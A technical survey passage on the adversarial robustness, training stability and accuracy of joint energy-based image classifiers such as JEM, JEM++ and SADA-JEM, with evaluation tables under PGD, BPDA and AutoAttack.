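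Grathwohl and colleagues' other measurements suggest the opposite. They measured confidence as the probability of the top class, and compared JEM's confidence in random CIFAR-10 images with its confidence in pure noise. JEM tended to be more confident about the noise. It was more confident about the real image in only 41% of pairs, compared with 97% for the standard classifier. The "car" test could easily miss this tendency, since JEM may be confident that noise belongs to some other class.

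Augustin and colleagues ran a harder test of the claim. They measured how often JEM-0 was more confident about a CIFAR-10 image than about an image from one of several outside sources, and found that it was in 75.0% of pairs. They then let an attacker change the outside images by up to 1.0 in L2 to raise JEM-0's confidence, and the figure fell to 14.6%. For a plain network it fell from 94.2% to 1.6%, and for a network adversarially trained at L2 0.5 it fell from 88.9% to 57.4%. Under attack, JEM-0 again lies between the other two, and a small change is usually enough to make it more confident about an outside image than about a CIFAR-10 image.

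The "car" test is even less informative about small changes to photographs. An attacker who wants JEM to call a frog a car starts with a photograph that already contains natural textures and shapes, and only has to raise the "car" logit above the "frog" logit while staying within ε. How realistic an image becomes over a long, unrestricted search from noise does not determine how far a photograph is from the nearest decision boundary. The two measures also rank the models differently. JEM produced more convincing cars than the network adversarially trained at L2 0.5, but networks trained that way resist L2 attacks of that size on about 70% of images, compared with about 40% for JEM-0.

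## Refining the input with Langevin steps before classifying

JEM-0 uses its energy only during training. The energy can also help at test time if a few Langevin steps refine the input before the network classifies it. Grathwohl and colleagues tested this with one step (JEM-1) and ten (JEM-10). Their attacks succeeded far less often against these versions than against JEM-0, but later evaluations suggest that most of the gain came from weaknesses in the attacks.

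### The procedure

Refinement with k steps and n chains works as follows:

1. Start n separate Langevin chains at the input x.
2. Run each chain for k steps. As in training, each step moves the image down the energy gradient and adds a little noise.
3. Compute the class probabilities at the end of each chain with the ordinary softmax.
4. Average the logarithms of these probabilities over the chains, and choose the class with the highest average.

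Writing x_i for the image at the end of chain i, the averaged score of class y is

score(y) = (1/n) Σ log p(y|x_i), with the sum running over the n chains

If k is 0, every chain ends where it began and the formula gives the ordinary classifier. Grathwohl and colleagues introduced the average to make the defence more deterministic, and so easier to attack, because a single noisy chain gives a slightly different answer each time.

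Averaging log-probabilities can give a different answer from averaging probabilities. A log-probability has no lower limit, so a single chain that gives the correct class a tiny probability can change the prediction. Suppose four of five chains give the correct class, "frog", a probability of 0.9 and "car" 0.1, while the fifth gives "frog" one in a million and "car" nearly 1. The average log-probability is −2.85 for "frog" and −1.84 for "car", so the prediction is "car", even though the average probability of "frog" is 0.72.

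### Why refinement might undo an attack, or lose the class

The idea has a precedent on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. The best defence there, by Schott and colleagues, compared an input with samples from a generative model of each class. Grathwohl and colleagues describe this as classifying a similar image from a region of higher density, where the model has seen enough data to be accurate, instead of the input itself. Generative models had not been good enough for anyone to make the approach work beyond MNIST, and Grathwohl and colleagues hoped JEM would help.

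A few steps towards higher density can shrink or amplify an adversarial perturbation, depending on the shape of the energy around the original photograph. Suppose the photograph lies at the bottom of a valley in the energy, and the attack has moved it a distance d up one side. If the energy has second derivative h in that direction, a Langevin step without noise changes d to (1 − h)d. With h = 0.3, ten steps shrink the perturbation to 3% of its original size. But if the photograph lies on a ridge, h is negative and the perturbation grows. With h = −0.1, ten steps make it 2.6 times as large.

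The chain also follows the energy of the image alone, so nothing keeps it in the original class. If density keeps rising beyond the decision boundary, as in the earlier two-class example, refinement pushes an attacked image further into the wrong class. Refinement can also change the class of an unattacked image. When Du and Mordatch ran their model's sampler from CIFAR-10 test images, about 10% of the objects turned into something else if the starting image was intact, and about 30% did if it was corrupted or partly masked.

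In their robustness tests, Du and Mordatch limited this drift by keeping the refined image within 0.03 of the input, which is close to the usual attack size of 8/255. Grathwohl and colleagues mention no such limit for JEM. Croce and Hein later found that refinement lowered accuracy on unmodified test images from 92.8% with no steps to 92.3% with one and 91.0% with ten.

### Attacking through the sampler

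In the JEM paper, Grathwohl and colleagues accounted for the refinement in their white-box attack by computing the PGD gradients through the Langevin steps. The attack was otherwise the same as for JEM-0 and used the same 300 images.

The derivative of one Langevin step with respect to the image is the matrix I − H, where I is the identity matrix and H contains the second derivatives of the energy. This matrix extends the factor 1 − h from above to all 3,072 pixel values. By the chain rule, the gradient through ten steps contains a product of ten such matrices. Directions in which refinement shrinks a perturbation therefore almost vanish from the gradient, and directions in which refinement amplifies a perturbation can dominate it.

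The exact gradient still accurately predicts the effect of very small changes to the input, but PGD takes larger steps. With ten refinements, the gradient may change so much within ε that its value at one point poorly predicts the effect of a PGD step. For this reason, long chains of computation are a known cause of gradient masking.

The published curves nevertheless suggested that refinement greatly improved robustness. Croce and Hein list the reported accuracy at ε = 8/255 as 19.8% for JEM-0, 41.8% for JEM-1 and 47.6% for JEM-10. JEM-10 seemed to match the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues, which reached 47.0%. Grathwohl and colleagues concluded that refinement raises robustness to the level of methods designed to provide it.

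At 8/255, the first step added 22 points, while the next nine together added only about six. One step may remove most of a perturbation, or the noise and second derivatives introduced by that step may make the attack much less effective.

### How much averaging the attack needed

Grathwohl and colleagues handled the noise with expectation over transformations. On JEM-1, they found a negligible difference between five chains and ten, and used five for all their published results. They didn't make this comparison on JEM-10 because ten chains took too long to run.

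For JEM-1, this comparison is reasonable evidence that noise was not the main obstacle. The noise in one step has a standard deviation of 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 1.3/255 on the scale used for ε. However, doubling the number of chains reduces the random error of an averaged gradient by only 29%, so an improvement that requires many more runs might not show up in the comparison.

The comparison is weaker evidence for JEM-10, where each chain receives noise ten times. Without correction from the energy gradient, the noise would build up to a standard deviation of about 4/255 per pixel value, half the size of the usual attack. The gradient could reduce or increase this noise, and it is unclear whether five chains are enough to average it out. The comparison also does not address masking from causes other than noise, since averaging more copies of a misleading gradient does not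 correct it.

### The cost of the attack

The compute needed for this attack explains several gaps in the evidence. For each image, PGD took 40 iterations from each of 20 starting points, and each iteration against JEM-10 ran five chains of ten steps. That makes

5 × 10 × 40 × 20 = 40,000

Attacking JEM-1 requires differentiating through 4,000 Langevin steps per image, not counting the binary search for the smallest successful ε, which repeats the attack at different limits.

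Each round of binary search takes 12 million Langevin steps to attack all 300 test images against JEM-10. Training JEM takes about 150 million, with 20 steps for each of 50,000 images on each of 150 passes. About a dozen rounds of the attack would therefore take as many Langevin steps as training the model did. Each attack step also takes more compute, because the attack, unlike training, differentiates through the sampler.

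Grathwohl and colleagues expected more refinement to make the model even more robust, but they lacked the compute to test this with attacks. With the 1,500 refinement steps that later researchers used, the attack would require 6 million Langevin steps per image.

### Checks without sampler gradients

Grathwohl and colleagues also ran the gradient-free boundary and pointwise attacks on the refined models. Refinement improved robustness against both, and more steps improved it further. PGD was again more successful than either attack.

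This result rules out the extreme case in which the gradients through the sampler contain no usable information, but it does not show that PGD came close to the best possible attack. Both gradient-free attacks search near the decision boundary for the smallest successful change, accepting or rejecting each move based on the predicted label. Refinement makes labels near the boundary vary from run to run, which could mislead the search even if larger changes within ε would reliably fool the model.

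They also ran a transfer test. They made L-infinity adversarial examples for JEM-0, then classified the same images with JEM-1 and JEM-10. Whenever refinement restored the correct class, they recorded the attack distance for that image as infinite. The examples transferred poorly, so they concluded that refinement can correct adversarial perturbations.

That conclusion is fair for those examples. Since the attack never differentiated through the sampler, the result also shows that refinement does more than disrupt the gradient computation. But the attacker didn't know about the refinement, so the result provides no evidence about one who does. A change that fools JEM-0 may fail after ten Langevin steps, while a different change of the same size may still work.

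The examples were also particularly easy to correct. The PGD attack used binary search to find the smallest ε that fooled JEM-0, so its examples had barely crossed the decision boundary and a slight movement could bring them back.

### AutoAttack on the refined models

In a harder version of the transfer test, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on JEM-0 over the whole CIFAR-10 test set and reused the resulting examples on JEM-1 and JEM-10. Their attacks also used no information about the refinement, but they did not minimize ε. The two APGD attacks use the full ε from the start and keep increasing their loss for 100 iterations.

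| Langevin steps | Clean accuracy | Reported at 4/255 | AutoAttack at 4/255 | Reported at 8/255 | AutoAttack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (JEM-0) | 92.8% | 50.8% | 42.6% | 19.8% | 6.4% |
| 1 (JEM-1) | 92.3% | 67.1% | 45.5% | 41.8% | 8.2% |
| 10 (JEM-10) | 91.0% | 72.6% | 48.0% | 47.6% | 9.9% |

These examples transferred well. At 8/255, ten refinement steps raised robust accuracy by only 3.6 points, compared with the reported 27.8, and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points. At 4/255, the gain in robust accuracy was 5.4 points.

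The results for individual attacks support the explanation that Grathwohl and colleagues' examples lay too close to the boundary. Square stops changing an image as soon as the label flips, so its examples should be easy to correct. At 8/255, its examples lowered JEM-0's accuracy by 19.7 points from its clean value, but the same examples lowered JEM-10's by only 11.7 points, so refinement removed about 40% of Square's effect. APGD-CE lowered JEM-0's accuracy by 85.6 points and JEM-10's by 79.3, so refinement removed only 7% of its effect.

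The table also shows that the white-box PGD attack through the sampler was far from the best available. It left JEM-10 with 47.6% accuracy, while examples made for JEM-0 left it with 9.9%, and an attacker who knows about the refinement can still use those examples. A transfer attack that beats a white-box attack is a standard sign of gradient masking.

Part of the difference comes from the general weakness of the PGD attack, which also overestimated JEM-0's robustness by 13.4 points. The overestimate for JEM-10 was 37.7 points, so refinement added about 24 points to the overestimate. Sampling error in 300 images is far too small to explain this increase. It probably occurred because PGD could not use its gradients through the sampler effectively.

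The transferred examples were generated without accounting for the refinement, so 9.9% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. An attack designed for the ten-step model could lower it further. But 9.9% is already low enough to refute the claim that refinement brings JEM to the level of adversarial training at 8/255.

### The refined IGEBM under the same attack

Grathwohl and colleagues also attacked IGEBM, Du and Mordatch's model, with ten steps of refinement and gradients through its sampler. Under L-infinity, it was more robust than JEM when ε exceeded 12/255 and more robust than the adversarially trained network above 18/255. Under L2, it became more robust than the adversarially trained network at ε = 280 and more robust than JEM at 525. These L2 values also appear to be in units of 1/255, which would make them about 1.1 and 2.1 for pixel values from 0 to 1, well above the usual limit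 of 0.5.

They described this as a stronger test than the original because the attacker now had the gradients of the refinement. But Du and Mordatch's own attack through the sampler had been less successful than one that ignored the sampler. The same kind of attack also overestimated JEM-10's robust accuracy at 8/255 by almost 38 points. The curves for IGEBM may therefore be too high as well.

The ε at which IGEBM overtakes JEM is uncertain for the same reason. It may be smaller than 12/255 if the true curve for refined JEM is much lower than the published one. A later measurement with much longer chains supports this.

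### Refinement with 1,500 steps

In *Stochastic Security*, Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020) investigated the question that Grathwohl and colleagues lacked the resources to test. They used an energy-based model to clean images for a separate, ordinary classifier, an approach known as adversarial purification. The chain has to run long enough to remove the perturbation but stop before it erases the features that identify the class. They therefore trained their energy-based model differently to suit long chains and refined each input for 1,500 steps.

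For comparison, they applied the same number of steps to JEM and IGEBM, using 1,000 test images for each. The PGD attack at 8/255 targeted the classifier alone, so it again did not account for the refinement.

JEM scored 75.5% on clean images and 23.8% on attacked ones. The longer chains seem to correct more attacks than ten steps can, although the 23.8% can't be compared directly with the 9.9% because PGD is a weaker attack than AutoAttack. But they also lower clean accuracy by about 17 points compared with JEM-0, which is a poor tradeoff since most of the attacked images are still misclassified.

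JEM's training may explain this loss. Its chains last 400 steps on average, so few reach 1,500, and images from chains that had run for a long time almost always looked like cars. A photograph refined for 1,500 steps may drift towards the same images. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu found that long chains in these earlier models produced oversaturated images, and Du and Mordatch had also seen this with IGEBM.

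IGEBM was less accurate but much more stable. It scored 48.7% on clean images, within a point of its accuracy without refinement, and 37.5% on attacked ones. Its robust accuracy was 14 points above JEM's at 8/255, whereas JEM was more robust in Grathwohl and colleagues' ten-step comparison. With 1,000 images, the margin of error on each figure is about 3 points, so chance does not explain the difference. The longer chains or the change of attack might explain part of it.

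*Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models* (2021), by Yoon, Hwang and Lee, repeats the same two pairs of figures. Yoon and colleagues mark both rows as borrowed, and the numbers match those of Hill, Mitchell and Zhu. They list the figures under "preprocessor-blind" attacks, in which the attacker can see the classifier but not the refinement, and call this the weakest attack on their list. The 23.8% is therefore not JEM's robust accuracy under a white-box attack.

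### Attackers who know about the purifier

Other purification methods show how much a blind attack can overstate robustness. The usual way to attack a purifier without differentiating through it is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real purifier, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image, and applies that gradient to the original input as if purification had changed nothing. For a Langevin sampler, this replaces the product of matrices I − H with the identity matrix, which avoids vanishing and exploding gradients and makes each iteration require much less computation.

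Yoon and colleagues list 78.9% robust accuracy for the purifier of Hill, Mitchell and Zhu under the blind attack, but 54.9% under BPDA combined with expectation over transformations, which takes the purifier into account. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu did not run this second attack on JEM or IGEBM. They suggested that attacks through the full sampler may suffer from obfuscated gradients, which would fit the JEM-10 results.

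Yoon and colleagues argue that energy-based models like JEM are poorly suited to refinement because maximum-likelihood training fits the energy, while refinement uses its gradient, which can be badly wrong even when the energy is nearly correct. They instead trained a network to predict the gradient directly by having it remove noise from images. Their defence adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to the input, about eight times the largest change the attacker can make to a pixel value, and then removes it in a few steps. They repeat this process ten times and average the probabilities themselves, so no single run can dominate the result as it can in JEM's formula.

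This defence had 86.1% accuracy on clean inputs, 80.2% under the blind attack and about 70% under BPDA with averaging. Without the added noise, it scored 76.9% under BPDA but only 47.6% under SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates gradients by querying the defended model at random nearby points. BPDA had therefore missed many adversarial examples that an attack with less information could find. Like this version, JEM's refinement starts from the input without first adding large noise to mask the attack, and Grathwohl and colleagues' gradient-free checks did not include an attack like SPSA.

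The 70% figure has its own weakness. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), which re-examines the method, points out that the strongest attack reported against it approximates the iterative purification as the identity. A better approximation might find more adversarial examples.

The later paper *EBM Life Cycle* (Hill, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) trained energy-based models differently depending on how long their chains were meant to run. It used short chains to generate images, medium ones to defend against adversarial attacks, and long ones to model the probability of images. JEM uses one energy function for both generation and refinement, and its training did not prepare it for long chains that start at photographs.

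Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, have since become common purifiers, and researchers have had the same problems testing them. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a comprehensive evaluation that found the early robustness gains of these purifiers were overestimated, and says researchers still debate how to treat randomness properly in such tests.

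## Changes that made training stable and accurate

Refinement adds little to JEM's robustness under strong attacks, so any larger gain has to come from training. Later researchers mostly worked on stability and accuracy instead, because JEM's training tends to break down partway through and produces a less accurate classifier than standard training does. Their changes raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.9% to about 96%. Some also tested robustness, which gives evidence on whether a better joint model is also more robust.

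### Why JEM's training diverges

Training works only while real and generated images have energies in the same range, because the network must then learn meaningful differences between them to lower its loss. Grathwohl and colleagues found that a rare image in the replay buffer can fall outside this range. Its energy is far above the average, higher even than that of random noise, and its gradient with respect to the weights is orders of magnitude larger than those of the other images. It therefore dominates the update, and the model diverges. The update is also useless, since it raises the energy of an image to which the model already assigns extremely low probability.

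Yang and Ji noticed that when training diverges, the sampler produces images with extreme pixel values. They wrote that they were still investigating the cause. One plausible cause is that the sampler's steps overshoot the energy minimum. Without noise, a Langevin step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − h, where h is the second derivative, so the distance shrinks only if h is between 0 and 2. With h = 3, each step moves the image to the opposite side of the minimum at twice the distance, and after ten steps it is about 1,000 times as far away as at the start. No real energy function has this shape everywhere, but the example shows how steps meant to lower the energy can raise it.

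Grathwohl and colleagues tried clipping the gradients, clipping the energies and ignoring images with unusual energies, but found no such rule that stabilised training without making the model worse at classifying or generating images. Only lowering the learning rate and taking more Langevin steps per update helped consistently, and both slow learning down. Usually they reloaded a saved copy of the model and continued with a different random seed. This worked less well late in training, so they raised the number of Langevin steps from 20 to 40.

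Starting every chain afresh would avoid the old samples, but it required 80 steps per update, which made training too computationally demanding. The buffer was therefore a compromise, with less computation per update but more breakdowns.

Other researchers had the same trouble with the published code. Yang and Ji found that it regularly diverged before the 60th pass through the data. Grathwohl, Kelly and colleagues (*No MCMC for me*, 2020) had to restart training several times and quadruple the number of steps to complete 200 passes. A finished model described as "JEM with 20 steps" may therefore have needed 40 or more steps for part of its training.

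*Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) weights generated images by their likelihood, using a softmax over the batch, whereas JEM weights them all equally when raising their energy. If one image's energy is 10 higher than another's, its weight is smaller by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. An image with unusually high energy therefore has almost no influence on the update.

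### Two sources of lost accuracy

JEM reaches 92.9% accuracy, 2.9 points below a standard Wide-ResNet-28-10. Removing batch normalisation accounts for about 2.2 points of this gap, and joint training itself for only 0.7. Restoring batch normalisation could recover more accuracy than any improvement to the likelihood term.

### VERA: replacing the sampler with a generator

Grathwohl, Kelly and colleagues removed the Langevin sampler from training altogether. Their method, VERA, trains a second network, a generator, to produce the images that the energy model needs for comparison. It relies on the identity

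log Z = max over q of [ H(q) − average of E(x) over images x drawn from q ]

where q is any distribution over images and H(q) is its entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. The maximum is reached when q equals the model's own distribution. The generator therefore learns to produce images that have low energy but are also varied, while the energy model learns to tell them from real ones. One pass through the generator replaces a whole chain of Langevin steps.

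On images, VERA's model did not learn until the entropy was multiplied by 0.0001. This is equivalent to sampling from a model whose energies are all multiplied by 10,000, close to the factor of 20,000 implied by JEM's reduced noise. VERA therefore avoids the long chains but keeps much of JEM's approximation.

Grathwohl, Kelly and colleagues report that VERA never diverged and trained 2.8 times as fast as JEM's published code. VERA also trained without the Gaussian noise that JEM adds to its training images. JEM's training diverges very quickly without that noise.

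VERA's accuracy depends on α, the weight of the classification term relative to the likelihood term. With α = 100, VERA reached 93.2% accuracy and a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 30.5, compared with 92.9% and 38.4 for JEM. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and is lower for better images. With α = 1, VERA's FID improved to 27.5 but its accuracy fell to 76.1%. JEM also gives the two terms equal weight, yet its accuracy is less than a point below that of VERA with α = 100, so the likelihood term must affect the network quite differently in the two methods.

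Grathwohl, Kelly and colleagues reported no adversarial attacks on VERA, and its robustness can't be inferred from JEM's. At α = 100, the likelihood term contributes little relative to the cross-entropy. If that term is what makes JEM more robust than a standard classifier, VERA may have lost some of that added robustness.

### JEM++: a sampler that cannot run away

Yang and Ji kept JEM's single network and objective but changed how the sampler moves, how much computation each step takes, and where the chains start.

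The first change limits the sampler's steps. Before each step, JEM++ clamps every component of the energy gradient to lie between −1 and 1, then multiplies it by 0.1. No pixel value can move by more than 0.1 in one update, on a scale from −1 to 1, apart from the added noise. In JEM, a gradient component of 50 would move the pixel value by 50. The clamp makes the sampler resemble PGD: wherever the gradient is larger than 1, only its sign matters, as in an L-infinity attack. (Grathwohl and colleagues had also tried clipping gradients, but they don't say whether they clipped those of the sampler or those of the weights.)

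The second change makes updates cheaper by reusing gradients, a technique that Yang and Ji took from YOPO ("You Only Propagate Once"), a method for speeding up adversarial training. By the chain rule, the gradient of the energy with respect to the image is a product of two factors:

- how the energy depends on the output of the network's first layer
- how that output depends on the image

Computing the first factor requires a forward and backward pass through the whole network, while the second involves only one layer. JEM++ computes the first factor, holds it fixed for N updates of the image, and repeats this M times. With M = 10 and N = 5, JEM++ updates the image 50 times using about ten full passes.

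The saving is smaller than it sounds for a standard Wide-ResNet, whose first layer is a plain convolution. Convolution is linear, so the second factor is the same for every image. The first factor is frozen too, so all five updates are identical and add up to one step five times as long. In such a network, JEM++ is faster because it takes fewer, longer steps, which the clamp keeps within bounds.

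The third change concerns the 5% of chains that restart at each training step. JEM starts them from uniform noise. Yang and Ji compute the mean and covariance of each class's training images and start the chains from samples from the corresponding Gaussians. The means look like blurred average images of each class, so the chains begin much closer to real photographs and need fewer steps to reach low energy.

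These starting points also solve the problem with batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations using their mean and variance over the current batch. This works well if all the images in the batch come from similar distributions. Noise and photographs produce very different activations, so the estimated statistics suit neither. When Yang and Ji enabled batch normalisation in JEM with the usual noise, the model neither classified accurately nor generated realistic images. The Gaussian starting points have the same means and covariances as real images, which narrows the difference enough for training to succeed. (Grathwohl and colleagues published no details of how they later got it to work.)

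Batch normalisation allows a much higher learning rate. JEM uses the Adam optimiser with a rate of 0.0001 and diverges easily at higher rates, whereas JEM++ uses stochastic gradient descent with an initial rate of 0.1.

| Model | Accuracy | FID | Minutes per pass through the data | Speed relative to JEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM, 20 steps | 92.9% | 38.4 | 30.1 | 1 |
| JEM++, M = 5 | 91.1% | 37.9 | 12.5 | 2.4 |
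| JEM++, M = 10 | 93.5% | 37.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 |
| JEM++, M = 20 | 94.1% | 38.0 | 32.5 | 0.9 |

The speeds exclude time spent restarting JEM's training, so the practical advantage over JEM is larger. The FID values of JEM and JEM++ are only roughly comparable because the two teams measured them differently.

JEM++ did not diverge with M = 20 full passes, and Yang and Ji chose M = 10 as the best balance between speed and stability. They called the version with M = 5 "highly stable", but in a later paper the same group reported that it can easily diverge early in training and marked its result as coming from unstable runs. So JEM++ still needs a fair number of full passes to be reliable.

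Yang and Ji also removed the changes one at a time, with M = 10. Accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.9% without the clamp, and to 92.5% with Adam in place of ordinary gradient descent. It fell to 91.1% without batch normalisation, but that version also had to use Adam, so removing batch normalisation accounts for about 1.4 points of the drop and the change of optimiser for the other point. Starting from noise without batch normalisation gave 88.6%, but that run diverged after 28 passes, so the figure comes from a model that had not finished training.

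They conclude that every component helps. This holds for accuracy, but the clamp made the generated images slightly worse (FID 37.1, compared with 36.0 without it).

In Yang and Ji's PGD tests, the curves for JEM++ were similar to JEM's, and so below those of the adversarially trained network. They don't report the number of PGD steps or restarts, and they ran no stronger attack. Their conclusion nevertheless lists adversarial robustness among the tasks on which JEM++ achieves state-of-the-art results in most cases. The curves show the more modest result that JEM++ keeps JEM's robustness while training more reliably and classifying more accurately.

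### SADA-JEM: flatter minima and unaltered images

*Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models*, by Yang, Su and Ji, introduces SADA-JEM, which builds on JEM++. SADA-JEM keeps the Gaussian starting points of JEM++ but updates the weights differently and changes which images the likelihood term uses.

The new way of updating is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Ordinary training looks for weights θ with a low loss. SAM looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

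min over θ of [ max over shifts s of length at most ρ of loss(θ + s) ]

At each update, sharpness-aware minimization approximates the nearby weights with the highest loss by taking a single step of length ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there, then returns to the original weights and uses that gradient to update them. This doubles the computation needed to update the weights, but adds little to the total training time because the Langevin steps take up most of it.

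The second change is to data augmentation, which randomly flips, pads and crops training images so that the classifier trains on more varied examples. JEM uses augmented images for both its cross-entropy and likelihood terms. The likelihood term therefore learns the distribution of cropped and padded photographs, and the generated images show the same cropping and padding. At each step, SADA-JEM draws one batch of augmented images for the cross-entropy and another of unaltered images for the likelihood.

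Yang, Su and Ji tested the changes separately, with ten sampling steps:

| Training method | Accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| JEM | 89.5% | 36.2 |
| JEM with SAM | 90.1% | 35.0 |
| JEM++ | 93.5% | 37.1 |
| JEM++ with SAM | 94.1% | 36.6 |
| JEM++ without augmentation in the likelihood term | 93.6% | 12.9 |
| SADA-JEM (both changes to JEM++) | 96.0% | 11.4 |

Removing augmentation from the likelihood term accounts for nearly all of the improvement in image quality, but it barely changes accuracy by itself. SAM alone adds 0.6 points of accuracy, and the two changes together add 2.5 points, far more than the sum of their separate effects.

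The learning-rate schedule may explain much of the difference. SADA-JEM was stable enough to train with a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually instead of in a few large drops. Yang, Su and Ji say that this schedule gave much better accuracy and FID on CIFAR-10, and that the other versions in the comparison were too unstable to train with it. So the last row also differs from the others in its schedule, and part of SADA-JEM's accuracy comes indirectly from its stability.

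SAM's ρ also has to be tuned. Accuracy was 94.8% at ρ = 0.05, reached 96.0% at ρ = 0.2 and fell to 91.9% at ρ = 0.8.

Yang, Su and Ji attribute SADA-JEM's success to a smoother energy landscape, and suggest that the smoothness might also make the model more robust. Their plots show how the total energy of a sample of training images changes with the weights, whereas an attacker changes only the pixels. Smoothness in the weights and smoothness in the pixels are related, since changing either the first layer's weights or the image alters that layer's output. But a model can be insensitive to small shifts of its weights and still be sensitive to a carefully chosen change to its input, so testing the model with attacks is the only way to determine whether SAM improves robustness.

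### More sampling steps in training lower robustness

Yang, Su and Ji trained SADA-JEM with K = 5, 10 and 20 Langevin steps per update. K counts steps during training and is separate from the number of refinement steps that JEM-1 and JEM-10 run on a test image.

| K | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | FID on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Density score against house numbers | Density score against celebrity faces |
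|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.5% | 9.4 | 75.0% | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 96.0% | 11.4 | 76.4% | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 96.1% | 13.1 | 77.3% | 0.98 | 0.95 |

CIFAR-100 is a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. The density scores measure how well a model's density separates CIFAR-10 from other images, and JEM scored only 0.67 and 0.75. Yang, Su and Ji think training on cropped and padded images had spread JEM's density too widely.

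With more steps (a larger K), the model classifies more accurately and its density better separates CIFAR-10 from other images, but its generated images get worse. Yang, Su and Ji also found that a larger K "undermines the robustness significantly" under PGD. They published these results only as curves, so the size of the drop is hard to state precisely.

The cited explanation comes from *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*. Longer chains reach images with lower energy, which are closer to real photographs. Training then raises the energy of these images and lowers the energy of the nearby photographs, so the energy changes more sharply around the real data.

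This explanation is plausible for attacks that lower the true class's logit. If the energy rises steeply around a confidently classified photograph, that logit falls steeply, and an attacker can reduce it substantially with a perturbation no larger than ε. The explanation applies less well to attacks that raise a rival logit, as the earlier two-class example showed. Yang, Su and Ji did not measure how sharply the energy changes with the pixels, so the mechanism remains a hypothesis.

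Whatever the cause, the classifier in these experiments became easier to fool when the samples looked more like photographs. This weakens the hope that more realistic samples in joint training would correct the classifier's errors in the regions where attackers search.

The number of sampling steps, K, also complicates comparisons with JEM, because JEM's users often have to double K to keep training from diverging, and this may itself reduce robustness. Yang, Su and Ji report that SADA-JEM is about as robust as JEM overall, and more robust than JEM with K = 20 when SADA-JEM uses a smaller K. In their abstract, they describe this as outperforming JEM "by a notable margin", which fits only the versions with few steps.

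### How strong the attacks on SADA-JEM were

Yang, Su and Ji say that they went beyond plain PGD by adopting expectation over transformations and the BPDA approximation, because gradients can be misleading. Hill and colleagues had used both techniques against energy-based purifiers. They help an attacker only if the defence refines its input or is otherwise random or hard to differentiate. Yang, Su and Ji do not mention refining the test images. Without refinement, SADA-JEM is an ordinary deterministic network, so averaging repeated runs changes nothing and both techniques reduce to PGD. In their results caption and conference slides, they describe the attacks simply as PGD. They report no results with AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack.

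Jiang and colleagues later ran PGD on the same types of model and found a much larger difference between them. Robust accuracy was 0.06% for a standard classifier, 7.28% for JEM, 43.64% for SADA-JEM and 55.08% for a network adversarially trained with PGD. SADA-JEM's robust accuracy was six times JEM's and not far below that of the adversarially trained network. This is hard to reconcile with the SADA-JEM paper's finding that SADA-JEM is about as robust as JEM.

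Part of the disagreement may come from the number of sampling steps or the strength of the two PGD attacks. Jiang and colleagues' result for JEM is close to the 6.4% that AutoAttack found at 8/255, so if they used the same ε, their PGD attack was nearly as effective as AutoAttack against that model. It may have been less effective against SADA-JEM, because PGD's gradients can lead to adversarial examples more reliably in some networks than in others. A rise from 7% to 44% without any adversarial training needs a stronger test before it can be treated as real robustness.

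### Whether the improvements moved together

Stability and accuracy clearly improved together. Better starting points made batch normalisation and a higher learning rate possible in JEM++, and SADA-JEM's added stability made a better learning-rate schedule possible. But much of the gain came from techniques that also help ordinary classifiers. Comparing each joint model with a classifier that uses the same techniques gives a different picture:

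| Joint model | CIFAR-10: joint model | CIFAR-10: classifier only | Loss | CIFAR-100: joint model | CIFAR-100: classifier only | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM (no batch normalisation) | 92.9% | 93.6% | 0.7 | 72.2% | 74.2% | 2.0 |
| JEM++, M = 10 (batch normalisation) | 93.5% | 95.8% | 2.3 | 74.5% | 78.9% | 4.4 |
| SADA-JEM, K = 10 (batch normalisation and SAM) | 96.0% | 97.2% | 1.2 | 76.4% | 83.4% | 7.0 |

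On CIFAR-10, SADA-JEM comes within 0.2 points of a standard classifier, which scored 96.2% in Yang, Su and Ji's tests. But the same classifier trained with SAM reaches 97.2%. On CIFAR-100, the joint models became more accurate, but the gap between them and what their components could achieve without the likelihood term grew from 2 points to 7.

JEM++ was more stable and more accurate than JEM but about equally robust, and the SADA-JEM settings that gave the highest accuracy also gave the lowest robustness. Only Jiang and colleagues' PGD figures point to a large gain in robustness, and they don't separate the effects of SAM, the unaugmented images and the number of sampling steps.

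## Joint models and adversarial training under stronger attacks

SADA-JEM's 44% should be checked with a harder test, AutoAttack. Jiang and colleagues ran AutoAttack on JEM, SADA-JEM and JEM++, and compared the results with those of adversarially trained networks of the same size. All three joint models scored below every adversarially trained network, but by very different margins.

### Robust accuracy at 8/255

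The table below compares the CIFAR-10 results. LBGAT has the lowest AutoAttack score of the nine adversarial training methods that Jiang and colleagues list, LAS-AWP has the highest, and DHAT-CFA is one of the newest. SCORE, Gowal and colleagues' method, and Wang and colleagues' method add images from generative models to the training set.

Every network is a Wide-ResNet-28-10 except the last, which has 70 layers, each 16 times as wide as in the basic design. Its score comes from *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023), which calls it the previous state of the art.

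| Model | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | none | 96.1% | 0.06% | 0% |
| JEM | none | 92.9% | 7.28% | 4.28% |
| SADA-JEM | none | 96.0% | 43.64% | 29.63% |
| JEM++ | none | 93.7% | – | 41.06% |
| LBGAT | none | 86.2% | 52.66% | 50.23% |
| DHAT-CFA | none | 84.5% | 62.38% | 54.05% |
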